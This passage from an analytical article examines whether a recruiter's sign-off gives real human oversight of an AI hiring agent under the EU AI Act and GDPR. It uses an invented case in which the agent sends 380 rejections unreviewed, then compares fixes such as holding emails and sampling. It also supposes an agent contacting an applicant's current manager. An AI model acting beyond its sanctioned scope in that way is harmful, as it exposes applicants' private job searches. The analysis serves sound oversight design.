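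| 14(4)(b): stay aware of automation bias | A warning on the screen reminds her that the agent may be wrong, and she can remove names | She has no occasion to doubt the rejections, where misplaced trust does the most harm |
| 14(4)(c): interpret the output | She can compare the agent's reasons with each of the 20 applications | She cannot judge whether these are the best 20 without seeing some of the others |
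| 14(4)(d): disregard, override or reverse the output | She can remove any name, and the employer can write again to people it wrongly rejected | She cannot prevent any of the 380 rejections or reverse one on her own authority |
| 14(4)(e): intervene or stop the system | The stop button works | Nobody was watching when the emails went out |
| Article 26(2): competence, training, authority and support | She is a trained recruiter with full authority over the shortlist | She has neither the authority nor the time to review rejections |
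| GDPR, Article 22: real human involvement | A person chose the final candidates, and the rejections only follow from that choice | No person considered any of the 380 before the agent rejected them |

The recruiter's sign-off works fairly well for the 20 people on the list. She has their applications, can disagree with the agent, and signs off before the employer invites anyone to an interview. Points (b) and (c) are still open to dispute, but a regulator could reasonably accept her review of these 20.

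The 380 rejections are much harder to defend. Point (d) of Article 14 mentions reversing an output, so the provider could fairly argue that some corrections may come after the output takes effect. But the recruiter has no reason to reverse a rejection she has never seen, and an applicant who hears from the employer a week later may already have accepted another job.

Point (e) may affect the provider and the employer differently. The provider supplied a stop button, which on Wojdyło's reading may be enough if people can use it to prevent future errors. But the provider also chose a default setting that sends rejections at night. If the provider instructs employers to have someone supervise the run, this employer has broken its duty to follow the instructions. If the provider gives no such instruction, it would struggle to show that its oversight measures suit an agent this autonomous.

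Article 14 also requires that stopping the system leave it "in a safe state". If someone had stopped the agent after 200 emails, the applicants already emailed would have lost their chance, while 180 others with similar scores would still have been under consideration.

On staffing, the employer might reply that it made the recruiter responsible only for the shortlist, and that she has everything she needs for that job. That would mean the employer had assigned nobody to oversee the rejections.

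The morning review could still protect future applicants. Under Article 26(5), as the European Commission reproduces it, an employer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the employer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk covered by the Act, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Noticing that all 20 candidates were men could give the recruiter a reason to investigate before the agent handled another vacancy.

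Under the GDPR, the employer has a weak argument that the 380 rejections were not solely automated. The agent rejected those applicants before the recruiter chose anyone, so her choice cannot have caused their rejections. Even if she removed all 20 names, the 380 would remain rejected. The employer would therefore have to rely on one of the exceptions to Article 22, such as explicit consent.

Other duties help applicants challenge a decision. Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires the employer to tell them that it is using the system. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that deployers must also explain a high-risk system's role in decisions with significant effects. But an explanation after the rejection helps only those who ask for one in time to benefit.

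### Changing one feature at a time

The employer could change the arrangement in four ways. Each row below changes one feature of the original case and leaves the rest alone. The sample size and the two hours for criteria are assumptions:

| Change | What it repairs | What remains wrong | Extra working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold all rejections until the recruiter approves them | She can refuse the batch before anyone receives an email | Nobody has read the 380 applications | None, though applicants wait longer |
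| Show her 40 randomly chosen rejections | She can notice a pattern of mistakes | Nobody has read the other 340, and all the emails have gone | 2 hours, at three minutes each |
| Have her approve the criteria beforehand | She knows what the agent should look for and can remove a bad rule | Nobody checks how the agent applied the criteria before it sends the rejections | About 2 hours per vacancy |
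| Give her the authority and time to reopen any file | She can examine and correct any result | Her corrections come after the emails | 18.5 hours if she reads all 400 |

#### Holding the rejections

The simplest fix is to hold the emails, so that the rejections remain drafts until someone approves them. This also solves the problem of stopping the agent halfway, because nobody has received a decision yet. AESIA recommends prior validation in its family-aid example partly because the decision does not have to be immediate, and a job rejection usually doesn't have to be either.

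But the hold only creates an opportunity for review. If the recruiter approves the shortlist and the same click releases 380 rejections she hasn't read, she has delayed the automated decisions without taking part in them. The employer would have a better argument under point (d) of Article 14 but almost none under the GDPR.

#### Sampling the rejections

Suppose 19 of the 380 rejections, or 5%, were wrong. A random sample of 40 would contain two of them on average, and at least one about 89% of the time. But the recruiter also has to recognise the mistake. If she caught only a third of the mistakes she saw, as the physicians did with faulty drafts, she would find at least one in only about half of such samples.

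Sampling improves her ability to monitor the system under point (a), and it is much more useful if the employer delays the emails until she has checked the sample. Two wrong rejections in a sample of 40 would suggest about 17 more among the other 340. She could then hold the whole batch and have someone read it. If the emails had already gone out, the employer could only apologise and try to reopen the applications.

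Even a perfect sample provides little information about a particular applicant outside it. The UK ICO's draft guidance rejects spot checks for this reason, and the GDPR's test also applies to the individual decision.

#### Approving the criteria

An agent might treat a two-year career break as a lack of experience. A recruiter who discusses the criteria beforehand can rule this out for every applicant, including those whose files she never opens, which she couldn't do by reviewing only the 20 finalists.

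The agent may still misapply a good rule. If the job requires "experience of managing staff", the agent might miss an applicant who wrote that she "ran a team of six". Approving the criteria helps the recruiter understand the system and interpret its output, but the recruiter takes no part in deciding whether that applicant qualifies.

#### Authority and time

Giving the recruiter 20 hours and full access fixes the staffing problem more fully than any other change. She can compare the finalists with the people they beat and correct mistakes without asking her manager first. But if the emails have already gone out, she is only reconsidering automated decisions.

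#### Combining the changes

If the recruiter held the emails, sampled 40 rejections and approved the criteria, her review would take about 5.5 hours, including the original 90 minutes. If she also had authority to act on what she found, she could reasonably argue that her oversight meets Article 14, because she would understand the criteria, have some evidence about the rejections and be able to stop them. Under AESIA's advice, she would still have to validate each applicant's result, and the 340 unread rejections would probably still count as solely automated decisions under the GDPR.

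The safest arrangement combines the hold with the authority and time to read every file. The reading takes 20 hours, or less than seven hours each for three recruiters. Reading the applications without an agent would take about as long, so the employer loses much of the time it bought the product to save. The agent can still organise the files, point out relevant passages and schedule interviews. Even this review would not guarantee good decisions. If the recruiters caught a third of the 19 wrong rejections, about 13 would remain.

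Some jobs allow a quicker review. Suppose the job required a professional licence that 250 of the 400 applicants lacked, and the agent could check licences against an official register. If a recruiter needed 30 seconds to confirm each missing licence, those applications would take just over two hours. The other 150, at three minutes each, would take 7.5 hours. A person would still have considered every applicant, in a total of about nine hours and 35 minutes.

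In the UK, the employer could save most of the reading time by treating the rejections as automated and providing the required safeguards.

### An agent that only drafts

In a second invented case, the recruiter again has 90 minutes, and the vacancy has 20 applicants. The agent compares each application with the job description, then drafts an assessment and a reply. It cannot send anything because it has no access to the email system. The recruiter again has 4.5 minutes per person, but this time she reviews everyone who applied, including those the agent would reject.

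The agent is still high-risk because it evaluates applicants, but a final sign-off is much more likely to meet the oversight requirements here. The recruiter sees every result alongside the application behind it. She can rewrite an assessment or change a rejection to an interview before anyone hears from the employer, and stopping the agent halfway leaves only unfinished drafts. If she has the necessary training and authority, and considers each application herself, her review is also likely to meet the GDPR's test.

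Automation bias remains a problem, but she could reduce it by reading each application first and noting her own view. This might add a minute per applicant, which is a modest 20 minutes for 20 applicants but more than six and a half hours for 400.

Approval is easier still when the draft concerns no particular person. If an agent wrote a job advertisement, the recruiter could read all of it, correct the salary and publish it only when she was satisfied. Under the European Commission's draft, a tool that only checks advertisements for discriminatory wording falls outside the high-risk category for recruitment.

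If the employer let the assessment agent request references by email, the agent would no longer be harmless before approval. It might write to an applicant's current manager, who did not know she was looking for another job.
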